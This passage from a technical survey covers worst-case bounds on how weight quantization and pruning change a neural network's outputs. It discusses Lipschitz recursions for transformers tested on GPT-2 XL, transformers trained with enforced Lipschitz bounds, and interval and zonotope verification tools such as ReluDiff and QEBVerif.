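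The product of the norms is the larger problem, although Neyshabur and colleagues point out that it need not grow with depth if every norm is close to 1. In a residual network, the bound grows even then. A block whose sensitivity K is 1 has Λ = 2, so 96 blocks multiply the bound on an error by 2⁹⁶, whereas 96 plain layers with norm 1 leave it unchanged.

The lemma has long been used in generalization theory. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still describes it as essential and lists extensions to adversarial inputs and graph neural networks. The lemma does not cover attention or normalization, so a transformer needs a new proof.

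### A theorem for the whole transformer

Budzinskiy and colleagues give such a proof for a decoder-only transformer with normalization before each block and no mean subtraction. It is their Theorem 7.3, which their experiments section calls 6.3. As in their attention bound, they model quantization as a relative rounding error in each number and assume that these deterministic errors combine in the worst possible way. They measure the error by the largest entry of any token's vector.

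To bound K_m, they multiply the sensitivity of the attention or feed-forward layer by that of the normalization before it. Because normalization's sensitivity is inversely proportional to the length of the residual stream, the theorem has to assume a minimum length. After m blocks, every token's vector must have a length of at least

c · m^υ, with c > 0 and υ between 0 and 1.

The exponent υ describes how fast the stream grows with depth. At υ = 0, it need not grow. If the blocks' contributions point in unrelated directions, the stream's length grows roughly like a random walk and υ = 0.5, which Budzinskiy and colleagues describe as typical early in training. If the contributions keep pointing in the same direction, υ = 1. This pattern accompanies the single very large coordinate seen in many trained models. Faster growth is impossible because normalization limits the size of each block's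 input and therefore of its contribution.

With this assumption, the amplification factor is at most

Λ_m = 1 + χ/m^υ.

For a feed-forward block, χ is

(8/7) · (√d + 1)/2 · (g/c) · ‖W_up‖ · ‖W_down‖,

where d is the number of entries in the stream and g is the largest gain in the normalization. The 8/7 is a limit on the slope of the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The factor (√d + 1)/2 comes from measuring errors by their largest entry, and is 32.5 for d = 4096. For an attention block, ‖W_V‖·‖W_O‖ replaces the feed-forward norms, multiplied by a term for the queries and keys that grows with g². The theorem uses the larger of the two values for every block.

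Because c is in the denominator, χ measures the size of the weights relative to the length of the residual stream. If halving W_down and the attention output matrix in every block also halves the stream, χ and the bound on the relative error do not change. Shrinking these weights lowers the bound only if the stream shrinks proportionally less than they do.

### Exponential, sub-exponential and polynomial growth

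Since 1 + z ≤ e^z, the product of the Λ factors is at most e raised to the power χ(1 + 2^(−υ) + 3^(−υ) + …), with one term for each block. Budzinskiy and colleagues replace the sum with an integral. For D blocks, the resulting leading factor is exponential in D at υ = 0 (e^(χD)), sub-exponential at υ = 0.5 (e^(2χ√D)) and polynomial at υ = 1 (D^χ).

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 pairs of blocks, so D = 96. The table shows the leading factors and the product of Λ₂ through Λ₉₆, which are the factors applied to an error from the first block by the time it reaches the output.

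| Growth of the residual stream | Leading factor, χ = 1 | Multiplied out, χ = 1 | Leading factor, χ = 10 | Multiplied out, χ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (υ = 0) | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10⁴¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Like √m (υ = 0.5) | 3 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁶ | 1 × 10⁸⁵ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Like m (υ = 1) | 96 | 48.5 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹² |

At χ = 1, growth of the stream turns a useless bound into a moderate one. A longer stream makes the normalization less sensitive, so the later blocks add little to the error. At χ = 10, the bound is useless even in the best case. The leading factors also overshoot badly there, since a block with Λ = 11 enters the formula as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Multiplying the factors directly easily avoids this overshoot, but the remaining looseness is still enormous.

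In principle, making χ shrink in proportion to 1/D would solve the problem, because e^(χD) would then stay constant however deep the network is. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* models a residual network this way, with each of D steps contributing only 1/D of a fixed total, so the exponential in its bound does not depend on D. Budzinskiy and colleagues note that weights this small impede training, so in practice designers avoid them. The usual rule, which GPT-2 introduced, instead divides the initial output weights of each block by √D. This is enough for the bound if υ = 0.5, but it constrains only the starting point of training.

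The bound depends on the injected errors Ψ_m as well as on amplification, and these errors also vary with depth. If the model rounds the residual stream after each block, the rounding error is proportional to the stream's length, which can grow in proportion to m. At υ = 1, the total bound then grows like D² even when χ is tiny. If only the weights are quantized or pruned, there is no such rounding error, and for υ = 1 and χ below 1 the bound grows only in proportion to D.

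*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* gives an example in which errors from rounding the residual stream accumulate without cancelling. A running total starts at 0, increases by 1/D at each of D steps, and is rounded to a grid of spacing Δ after each addition. Without rounding, the total would end at 1. If D is larger than 2/Δ, each addition is less than half a grid step, so rounding removes it and the total stays at 0. With a spacing of 0.01, this happens for any D above 200. The rounding errors all have the same sign, and together they are as large as the exact result.

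### The test on GPT-2 XL

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested the theorem on two copies of GPT-2 XL, one with its trained weights and one with random weights on the scale normally used to start training. They ran both on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They did each calculation with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and again with 64-bit numbers (FP64) as a reference, so the difference between the two shows the rounding error accumulated at each depth.

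They first calculated, for each block, the products of weight norms that go into χ. In both models these were so large that χ was far above 1. The products for the trained model were 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude larger than those for the random one. This comparison is between terms in the bound, not measured errors. The gap narrows if the bound accounts for the one large coordinate in the trained model's stream, because most columns of W_up and W_V then matter much less. Even so, the authors call the worst-case bound "practically vacuous".

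A simpler limit on the logits needs no recursion. When d = 4096, the last normalization gives every vector a length of about 64, whatever the earlier blocks do. A row of the output matrix with weights spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, as in the example in the first section, has a length of about 3.7. No logit can then be larger than about 237 in size, so two models that share this output matrix can't differ by more than about 473 on any logit, even if random numbers replace all the weights in the blocks. A recursion that produces a limit of 10¹² on the logits therefore proves less than this calculation, which ignores the compression error.

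The theorem was more successful at describing how errors behave. In the random model, the measured error grew sub-exponentially with depth, as the theorem predicted, though more slowly than the bound. Its exponent grew like m^0.24, compared with m^0.4 in the bound. At the last block, these values are about 3 and 6.

The theory also predicted that multiplying the output weights of every block by the same number can affect the relative error only by changing how the stream grows. The results agree with this prediction. In the random model, the absolute error rose in proportion to the multiplier, and the relative error hardly changed. In the trained model, the proportionality failed between multipliers of 2 and 5, where the stream switched to a different pattern of growth, and returned for larger multipliers.

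Given how the trained model's residual stream grows, its error should grow polynomially, but the measured error grew exponentially, though slowly. Budzinskiy and colleagues suspect the mismatch comes from assuming that all blocks are identical, since the size of trained weights varies with depth. The result does not contradict the bound as an upper limit, because a polynomial of very high degree can lie far above a slow exponential for all 96 blocks.

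### What the assumptions mean for four bits and for pruning

The experiment tested FP32 rounding, which changes a number by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. The four-bit Qwen3-32B had a relative weight error of 9.5%, more than a million times as large, and at that scale some of the theorem's simplifications are no longer harmless.

The assumption of identical blocks is the least serious. The recursion also works when each block has its own Λ and Ψ, and only the simple formulas for growth with depth need values shared by all blocks. Using the largest Λ and Ψ across the blocks keeps the bound sound but loosens it.

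Dropping the second-order terms matters more. The theorem bounds the error by the sum of the Ψ terms plus a remainder, which is an unknown constant times the square of the quantization error. That square is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for FP32 but 0.01 for a 10% error, and the constant may itself include large amplification factors. Without a value for the remainder, the sum of the Ψ terms is an estimate of the worst-case error rather than a guaranteed bound.

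The rounding model doesn't fit coarse grids either. It limits each weight's error to a fixed fraction u of the weight's size, but a four-bit grid rounds the smallest weights to zero, which is an error of 100%. In the NVFP4 format, this happens to any weight smaller than a quarter of the scale it shares with its neighbours. Pruning also gives every removed weight an error of 100%. Since the analysis rounds both numbers in each product, its error term contains 2u/(1 − 2u), which is valid only while u is below one half. The theorem therefore doesn't cover heavy pruning, however small the removed weights are.

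A proof can avoid this restriction by calculating Ψ from the actual ΔW. If the input to a feed-forward layer has length at most R, splitting the difference as before gives a new error of at most

R · (‖ΔW_down‖·‖W_up‖ + (8/7)·‖Ŵ_down‖·‖ΔW_up‖).

This holds for weight errors of any size and requires only the norms of matrices that are already available. The bound in the previous section, which includes a limit on how much the attention shares can change, serves the same purpose for attention blocks.

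Λ is harder to repair because the theorem uses the slope of each block at the original stream, which is enough only for an infinitesimal error. A large error requires a limit on the slope everywhere between x_{m−1} and x̂_{m−1}, as *LoopQ* assumes in its version of the recursion. Once the accumulated error is as long as the stream, the line between those two points can pass close to zero, where normalization is most sensitive. The assumed minimum length would then have to hold for vectors that neither model produces.

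### Bounds that leave the constants open

Several 2026 papers on quantization contain a bound of this kind, usually in support of a new method. *LoopQ* proves the unrolled sum for a block that the model applies repeatedly, assuming a Lipschitz constant for each pass. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* proves it for residual transformers, where the amplification is the product of the factors 1 + K_m, and also assumes the constants. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines a layer-by-layer bound, again with assumed constants, and the margin condition from the first section to study whether advice on how to get a different decision from a model, such as a loan approval, still works after quantization. Its experiments are mainly on tables of personal data.

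In *QAM-W*, Sharma and Dobek (2026) bound the change in the logits by a constant L times the sum of the layers' output errors. They did not estimate L because such bounds for transformers are "usually too loose to be useful". Instead, they use the inequality to argue that a quantizer should reduce errors in a layer's output, not just in its weights. Over 37 combinations of method and model, they also report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the divergence of the original and quantized models' next-token probabilities and the increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Both measures describe the final output, so the correlation does not test the part of the argument that contains L.

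No one seems to have calculated the constants in these theorems for a real language model. The closest result is the calculation for GPT-2 XL, which gave numbers too large to be useful.

Even with unknown constants, a bound can help identify which errors to reduce, and most of the papers use it this way. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* uses its product to explain why errors in early blocks do the most damage and why it helps to quantize the blocks in order. Each block is then fitted to the slightly wrong inputs it receives from the blocks already quantized, so it can compensate for some of their error.

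The second explanation calls for caution, because lowering a bound does not necessarily lower the error. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) examines this in feed-forward networks where each layer's target can include a correction for inherited error, at any strength from zero to full. The correction does not always reduce the network's output error, and strengthening it can make the output worse. Even for a single layer that receives the same input with and without the correction, the correction reduces the error only if a certain inequality holds.

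Most guarantees for widely used quantizers still cover only a single layer. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) proves error bounds for OPTQ, better known as GPTQ, and for a newer method called Qronos. OPTQ rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. According to the paper, its results extend to plain feed-forward networks if the activation functions are Lipschitz. The paper leaves transformer layers to future work and describes guarantees for perplexity as an open problem.

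## Experiments that train transformers to have a small Lipschitz constant

The huge bounds in the previous section are for ordinary models, which were not trained to have small bounds. A designer can instead guarantee that a transformer has a small Lipschitz constant by restricting its weights throughout training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models with up to 145 million weights in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, and they list weight quantization among the possible uses.

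### Why input sensitivity limits the effect of weight errors

A small Lipschitz constant with respect to the input also helps limit how much compression changes the output, because a weight error in an early layer reaches the output only by changing the input to later layers. In *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) turn this into a rule for any network built from smaller parts, which they call modules.

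They give each module two quantities. Its sensitivity μ limits how much it can enlarge a small change in its input, and its norm limits how far a small change in its weights can move its output. If module 1 feeds module 2, small weight changes Δw₁ and Δw₂ move the final output by at most

μ₂·‖Δw₁‖ + ‖Δw₂‖,

and the pair has sensitivity μ₁μ₂. Large and colleagues prove that the pair obeys the same kind of limits as a single module, so one can keep applying the rule until it covers the whole network. The result has the same form as the error recursion. If every μ is 1, weight errors add up but are never amplified.

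(The paper writes the limit as a maximum, max(μ₂‖Δw₁‖/p₁, ‖Δw₂‖/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ add up to one. This is never smaller than the sum. Choosing p₁ and p₂ decides how much each layer learns per training step, which is what the paper is really about.)

The rule applies to infinitesimal changes, but it extends to finite rounding errors if the limits hold for all weights between the original and the compressed ones. For a single matrix, Large and colleagues prove the limits when both the matrix and its input have norm at most 1. If W and Ŵ both have norm at most 1, so does every weighted average of them, and the limit covers the full ΔW for such inputs.

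Their own transformer does not strictly meet the conditions. They set the weight norms at the start of training but did not enforce them afterwards, and some of their sensitivities are typical values rather than worst cases. For ReLU they use 1/√2, which suits vectors with as many negative as positive entries, but the sensitivity is 1 for a vector with only positive entries. Newhouse and colleagues adopted the design and tried to make it meet the conditions strictly.

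### Changes to the transformer

They measure a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is its length divided by √d. Normalization with the default gain produces vectors with RMS norm 1. The norm of a text is the largest RMS norm of any of its tokens. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply the RMS norm of a vector.

To stop the bound from doubling at every block whose constant is 1, they replace the ordinary residual connection with a weighted average,

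(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·F(x),

where N is the number of residual connections. If F has constant K, the step has constant at most 1 + (K − 1)/N. With K = 1 this is exactly 1 at any depth. With K = 2 and N = 24, the whole stack has a constant of about 2.7.

In attention, Newhouse and colleagues divide each dot product of a query and a key by dₕ, the number of entries in a query, instead of the usual √dₕ, which suits vectors that point in unrelated directions. If a query and a key with RMS norm 1 point the same way, their dot product is dₕ, so dividing by dₕ, unlike dividing by √dₕ, keeps every score between −1 and 1. Large and colleagues proved that attention with this scaling has Lipschitz constant 1 when the queries, keys and values have norm at most 1. Because the queries, keys and values are all computed from the same input, Newhouse and colleagues also divide the output by 3.

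The experiments remove all normalization, which is extremely sensitive to small changes in vectors near zero. They also divide the activation function GELU by 1.1289, its maximum slope, so that it never enlarges an error.

Finally, they cap the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. One method, spectral normalization, scales down the whole matrix. Another, the spectral soft cap, shrinks mainly the large singular values. Both work best with the optimizer Muon, whose updates have a known maximum operator norm, so one step can push a matrix only a limited distance past the cap. Across 2,400 small training runs, Muon reached a given loss with a lower Lipschitz bound than the more common optimizer AdamW.

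### How the bound follows from the weight norms

The calculation first bounds the norms of the activations, the vectors inside the network, because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on these norms and no normalization step resets them. The token vectors start with norm at most 1. Suppose the stream has norm at most A before a block. Attention averages the values, so its output has norm at most A·‖W_V‖·‖W_O‖/3. The feed-forward output has norm at most A·‖W_up‖·‖W_down‖/1.1289. Averaging these outputs with the old stream gives the bound for the next block.

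The Lipschitz constant comes next. Each residual step multiplies it by 1 − 1/N + K/N, where K is ‖W_up‖·‖W_down‖ for a feed-forward block. For attention, the constant with respect to queries, keys and values is at most

max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the three norms are the limits from the activation calculation. If every matrix has norm σ, then K for the whole attention block is σ²·max(1, σ²A²).

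With σ = 1, the activations never grow, and every K is 1, so the constant of the entire stack is also 1. Larger caps raise both the activation limit A and the stack's constant. The 145-million-weight model has 12 attention and 12 feed-forward blocks. If every matrix has norm 16, each pair of blocks multiplies A by 47, so A is about 10²⁰ after the last pair. Attention's constant grows with A², so the product of all the constants is about 10²⁷⁵.

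That figure is a rough reconstruction from the cap alone, but it is close to the 10²⁶⁴ that Newhouse and colleagues report. For a cap of 8, the same calculation gives 10¹³⁷, and they report 10¹³⁴. If the activation limit A stayed at 1 throughout, the product for a cap of 16 would be about 10⁵⁴, so the growth of A accounts for about 220 of the 275 orders of magnitude.

### Accuracy against the bound

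The constraint worked well in a small model. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 2 million weights and three pairs of blocks to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Its Lipschitz bound was below 2, its accuracy was 60%, and its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a widely used baseline that was twice as deep. They caution that the baseline may not be well tuned. Their lowest loss was 1.20, with a bound of about 6.

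Web text was much harder. They started from a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model like GPT-2 as quickly as possible, and measured how often each model's top prediction was the actual next token.

| Model | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline, no caps | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
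| Cap 1, spectral normalization | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Cap 8, spectral soft cap | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Cap 8, spectral normalization | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Cap 16, spectral normalization | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Most of the 10 in the second row comes from a factor of 8 that multiplies the final logits. The 10 needs small corrections before it can serve as a strict certificate. The published formula for feed-forward blocks divides by 1.1289 even though the rescaled GELU already includes that factor, which makes the result about 6% too low. Spectral normalization also relies on a quick estimate of the largest singular value, and the norms exceeded the cap by around 10%. A certificate would therefore require computing the norms of the final matrices.

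Matching the baseline required a norm cap of 16 and four times as many training tokens. A cap that high largely undoes the averaging in the residual connections. The product of two matrices of norm 16 can have a norm of up to 256, and dividing by 24 still leaves a factor of more than 10 per block.

LipsFormer (Qi and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier transformer design for images that Newhouse and colleagues adapted to text. It replaces LayerNorm with mean subtraction, weights its residual connections, and uses attention based on the angle between query and key. It controls the weight norms only at the start of training. Computing the angle requires dividing each vector by its length, which brings back the sensitivity near zero. The official code adds no small constant to the length, so a finite bound may not exist. Newhouse and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ under the square root, which contributes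 a factor of 1,000 to the Lipschitz constant of every attention block, or 10³⁶ over 12 blocks.

### What these constants mean for rounding

Rounding numbers between −1 and 1 to 8 bits typically changes them by about 0.002, so the error is on the order of 10⁻³. Suppose only the token vectors are rounded, with an error of this size. Multiplying this error by 10²⁶⁴ gives a limit of 10²⁶¹ on the change in the logits. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would require an error of 10⁻²⁶⁵, which takes about 880 bits per number.

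The bound is still very loose for errors in later layers, even though they pass through fewer blocks. With every matrix at the cap, the activation limit before the last feed-forward block is about 10¹⁹, so the proof guarantees only that a relative error of 10⁻³ in that block's two matrices changes its output by at most about 10¹⁷.

For the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10, the same error in the token vectors changes the output by at most 0.01. If every weight matrix also has an error of 10⁻³ in the operator norm, the modular rules give a total bound of roughly 0.03. The total stays small because the model divides each block's contribution by 24 before adding it to the residual stream.

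However, this bound limits the RMS change over all the logits, not the change in each one. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single logit can change by up to 224 times the RMS change if the others stay still, so an RMS change of 0.03 allows one logit to change by about 7. Even with a Lipschitz constant of 10, then, this bound usually can't guarantee that the top token stays the same. The lengths of the individual rows of the output matrix would probably give a tighter bound.

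### A loose bound or a sensitive model?

The jump from 10 to 10²⁶⁴ may mean that the bound is extremely loose, or that a capable language model needs to be very sensitive to some changes.

Newhouse and colleagues cite small activations as a sign that the 10²⁶⁴ bound is loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in the model with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. A vector's RMS norm can't exceed its largest entry, so the activations' norms stayed at least 17 orders of magnitude below the limit of about 10²⁰. But small activations do not by themselves prove low sensitivity. Setting A = 160 in every attention block of the reconstruction still gives a constant of about 10¹⁰⁷, which would hold only for texts that keep the activations that small.

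The accuracies are stronger evidence. With a cap of 8, the two methods in the table reached almost the same accuracy, though their bounds differ by a factor of 10²⁴. LipsFormer had a higher bound than the soft-capped model and a lower accuracy. Much of a bound's size is therefore unrelated to how well the model predicts. Similarly, two small image classifiers with bounds of 15 and 7,619 were both right about 45% of the time. In that case, though, the network with the lower bound was also less sensitive in practice, since it kept more of its accuracy when Newhouse and colleagues altered the images to fool it.

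Their training runs also happened to test the effect of rounding, because the matrix multiplications in the linear layers used 8-bit floating point. Rounding to even the finer of the two common 8-bit formats can change a number by about 6%. A model that actually amplified errors by anything close to 10²⁶⁴ could not have learned under those conditions. But the rounding was present throughout training, so the weights could adapt to it, which they cannot do when someone compresses a finished model.

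At the other end of the table, with a cap of 1, accuracy fell to 21.2%, and Newhouse and colleagues could not get high performance without relaxing the cap. This is evidence that transformers need some sensitivity to perform well. A likely reason is that attention needs large scores to focus on one token. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no token can receive more than e², or about 7.4, times the share of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, every token then gets less than 1% of the attention, so the model can hardly pick out one relevant word. Larger scores allow sharper attention, but they also make the shares more sensitive near a tie.

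This explains why a bound of 10 might be too strict for this architecture, but not why a model would need a bound of 10²⁶⁴, or even 10⁵⁴. Two token vectors of norm 1 can be up to 2 apart, so swapping one for the other can change a logit by 20 with a slope of only 10. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from difficulties in training, since Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the caps and scales and relied on trial runs.

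A theorem from 2026 supports the view that the architecture matters. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design blocks that subtract the gradient of a convex function. Their feed-forward block is

x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU and τ is at most 2/‖W‖². The whole block, including the residual connection, has constant 1. The proof uses the fact that the subtracted term opposes differences between inputs, which is exactly the cancellation that the factor 1 + K ignores. Attention gets a similar form, in which one matrix serves for both the scores and the values.

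Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers of this kind can approximate, as closely as desired, any function that outputs a single number, provided that the inputs are bounded and the function has Lipschitz constant 1 in the current token and some finite constant C in the rest of the text. Rescaling extends this to larger constants. So a small guaranteed constant does not rule out a good approximation when the target function is not too steep. The theorem does not bound the size of the network or show that training would find it. C can also be large. It is defined relative to the average distance the tokens move, so if changing one word in a text of n words must change the output by a fixed amount, C has to grow in proportion to n.

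Menon (2025), in *LipShiFT*, trained a Lipschitz-constrained relative of the vision transformer and found that the training method acts as a strong regularizer, which restricts what the weights can learn. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, instead rewarded transformers for stability under random noise, and training on next-token prediction became about 75% faster. Random noise tests typical sensitivity, so low typical sensitivity seems compatible with good predictions, even if models with a low worst-case bound have so far predicted less well.

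The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is very probably far too loose, but the true Lipschitz constant of a capable model could still be well above 10. Searching for the small input change that moves the logits most would give a lower bound on that constant. Quantizing the finished models would show whether the caps help with compression. No published study seems to have compressed these models after training, although the checkpoints are public in the dataset *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025). Newhouse and colleagues suggest low-precision use as future work, and *Modular Manifolds*, a 2025 research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, lists the effect of weight constraints on low-precision training as an open question.

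## Certificates computed with intervals and zonotopes for small feed-forward networks

The proofs so far reduce each weight matrix to its norm, a single number set by the worst-case input direction. Verification tools can instead use every individual weight. Given a network and a set of inputs, they calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer, ending with a range for the output, which serves as the certificate. The first tools to compare a network with its compressed version handled plain feed-forward ReLU networks, which have no attention, normalization or residual connections.

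### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is ordinary arithmetic on ranges. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their difference is [a − d, b − c]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. Weights can be intervals too. Rounding to a grid with step 0.2 changes a weight by at most 0.1, so the interval [0.9, 1.1] covers every possible result for a weight of 1.

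In a network that consists of this one weight, with inputs x between 0 and 10, the original output is in [0, 10] and the compressed output is in [0, 11]. Subtracting the first interval from the second puts the compression error in [−10, 11]. This bound is sound but far too wide, because the intervals give the range of each output but not which input produces which output. An error of −10 would require x to be 10 in the original network and 0 in the compressed one, although both receive the same input.

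Subtracting the weights before multiplying by the input fixes the problem in this example. The error is (w′ − w)x, where w′ is the compressed weight. Since w′ − w is in [−0.1, 0.1] and x is in [0, 10], the exact range of the error is [−1, 1].

This loss of information is called the dependency problem, and finer quantization doesn't fix it. If w′ equals w, the true error is zero, but subtracting the two output intervals still gives [−10, 10]. The width comes almost entirely from the range of inputs.

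### Abstract interpretation and zonotopes

Interval arithmetic is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, which runs a program or network on sets of values instead of single values and enlarges the sets wherever necessary to stay sound. A small network in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) shows how the choice of set matters. It takes inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, applies ReLU to each, and adds the results.

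With intervals, x₁ + x₂ is in [0, 2] and x₁ − x₂ is in [−1, 1]. ReLU turns the second interval into [0, 1], so the output is in [0, 3]. The true range is [0, 2], because an output near 3 would need x₂ to be 1 in one neuron and 0 in the other.

A zonotope keeps track of such connections. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The inputs become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so

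x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

If the network added these two values without applying ReLU, ε₂ would cancel and leave 1 + ε₁, whose exact range is [0, 2], while intervals would give [−1, 3]. Zonotopes handle every matrix multiplication exactly in this way.

ReLU needs an approximation, because its graph bends at zero and a sum of noise symbols can only describe a straight line. When a neuron's input is always positive or always negative, the bend doesn't matter. Otherwise, a linear relaxation encloses the graph between two parallel lines. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, ReLU(z) always lies between λz and λz − λl, with λ = u/(u − l). The neuron x₁ − x₂ has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. The zonotope represents this strip with a new noise symbol:

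ReLU(x₁ − x₂) → 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

Adding the other neuron gives 1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, whose range of [0, 2.5] is tighter than the intervals' [0, 3] but still not exact. Athavale and colleagues get [0, 3] from their zonotope because they make the constant and the ε₃ term twice as large as this formula requires. Every neuron whose input can have either sign adds another symbol and some slack, so the bound gets looser as the network gets deeper or the input region gets larger.

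### A certified region of weight changes

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) study how far a classifier's weights can move before its answer for a given image might change. They let every weight in a layer change by up to ε in either direction and look for the largest ε at which the correct class provably keeps the highest score.

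The calculation is simplest when only one layer changes. The earlier layers still produce the same vector a, so the input to each neuron in the changed layer moves by at most ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). Linear relaxations carry these ranges through the remaining layers to give a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on each of the others. Because a larger ε only widens the ranges, Weng and colleagues can find the largest certified ε by binary search.

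When several layers change, the input to the second changed layer is already uncertain, and that layer's weight errors multiply the uncertainty. For this case, Weng and colleagues use the single-layer method up to the second changed layer and interval arithmetic from there on. Their printed formula for the lower limit has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign to be sound. For one weight of 1, an input of exactly 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives 1.1 instead of 0.9.

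The experiments used fully connected classifiers with 2 to 10 layers and four standard image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The table covers the last four layers of a ten-layer network, with one layer changed at a time. The attack column gives the size of the weight change that an existing attack method used to make the MNIST network misclassify chosen images. The last column converts the MNIST certificate into a number of bits, assuming the same grid from −0.1 to 0.1 as in the earlier example.

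| Changed layer | Certified ε, MNIST | Certified ε, CIFAR-10 | Change made by attack, MNIST | Bits needed, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.000004 | 0.042 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.00005 | 0.048 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.052 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 4 |

Four bits are enough in the output layer, as the margin condition suggests, but three layers earlier the certificate requires 16. Weng and colleagues attribute this difference to the relaxations, which become looser with every layer they pass through. The attacks support this explanation. From layer 10 to layer 7, the change found by the attack shrank by less than half, while the certified size fell by a factor of about 4,000. The attack doesn't measure the true tolerance, though, because it may miss smaller changes that would work and is also designed to leave the answers for other images unchanged.

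A certificate for a single image is useful only before quantization has fixed ΔW. Weng and colleagues therefore used the certified sizes to constrain a quantizer, keeping each layer's weight changes within the median certified size for 100 training images. This raised test accuracy by around 10% on an eight-layer classifier of house numbers. The resulting network is not certified, because the median is too large for half of the images and each size is valid only if no other layer changes.

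### Propagating the difference between two networks

Once ΔW is fixed, the aim is usually a limit on the error for a whole region of inputs. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced a way to do this in *ReluDiff* (2020), by applying the trick from the one-weight example at every layer. If δ = x̂ − x is the difference between the vectors that enter a layer of the compressed and the original network, the difference after the matrix multiplication is

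Ŵx̂ − Wx = Ŵδ + ΔW x.

The error recursion uses almost the same split, but with norms, whereas the tool works neuron by neuron with the actual weights.

Subtracting the original weights from the quantized ones before computing intervals can give a much tighter error bound. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that calculates 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, where quantization changes the weights to 1.25 and −0.25. If x₁ is in [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ is in [0.2, 0.6], the original value is in [0.36, 0.92] and the quantized value is in [0.35, 0.95], so subtracting the intervals gives an error in [−0.57, 0.59]. Subtracting the weights first gives an error of 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂, which is in [−0.01, 0.03], an interval 29 times narrower.

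ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. If a neuron's inputs in the two networks differ by an amount in [−0.01, 0.03], so do its outputs. If the neuron is certain to be inactive in both networks, the output difference is zero. *NeuroDiff* (2020), the successor to *ReluDiff*, uses finer approximations to tighten the intervals.

Zonotopes alone don't remove the dependency problem when the tool analyses the two networks separately. When it compares the small network of Athavale and colleagues with an identical copy, the input symbols ε₁ and ε₂ cancel, but each copy has its own symbol for the ReLU approximation. Those symbols don't cancel, so the error interval is [−0.5, 0.5]. Difference propagation starts with δ = 0 and ΔW = 0, so it gives exactly zero.

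### QEBVerif

*ReluDiff* can bound the effect of quantizing the weights, but many devices also round the activations. QEBVerif, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, covers both. In their example, rounding the activations to multiples of 0.25 can add as much as 0.125 to the error in either direction, far more than the rounded weights contribute for this neuron.

QEBVerif first propagates the difference between the two networks layer by layer, using either intervals or symbolic bounds. The symbolic bounds are expressed in terms of the network's inputs, which preserves some dependencies between layers. If the resulting interval is small enough, the proof is complete. If not, QEBVerif writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For instance, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU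 neuron is active. The commercial solver Gurobi then searches for an input at which the error reaches the limit. This step does not approximate ReLU or rounding, so with enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

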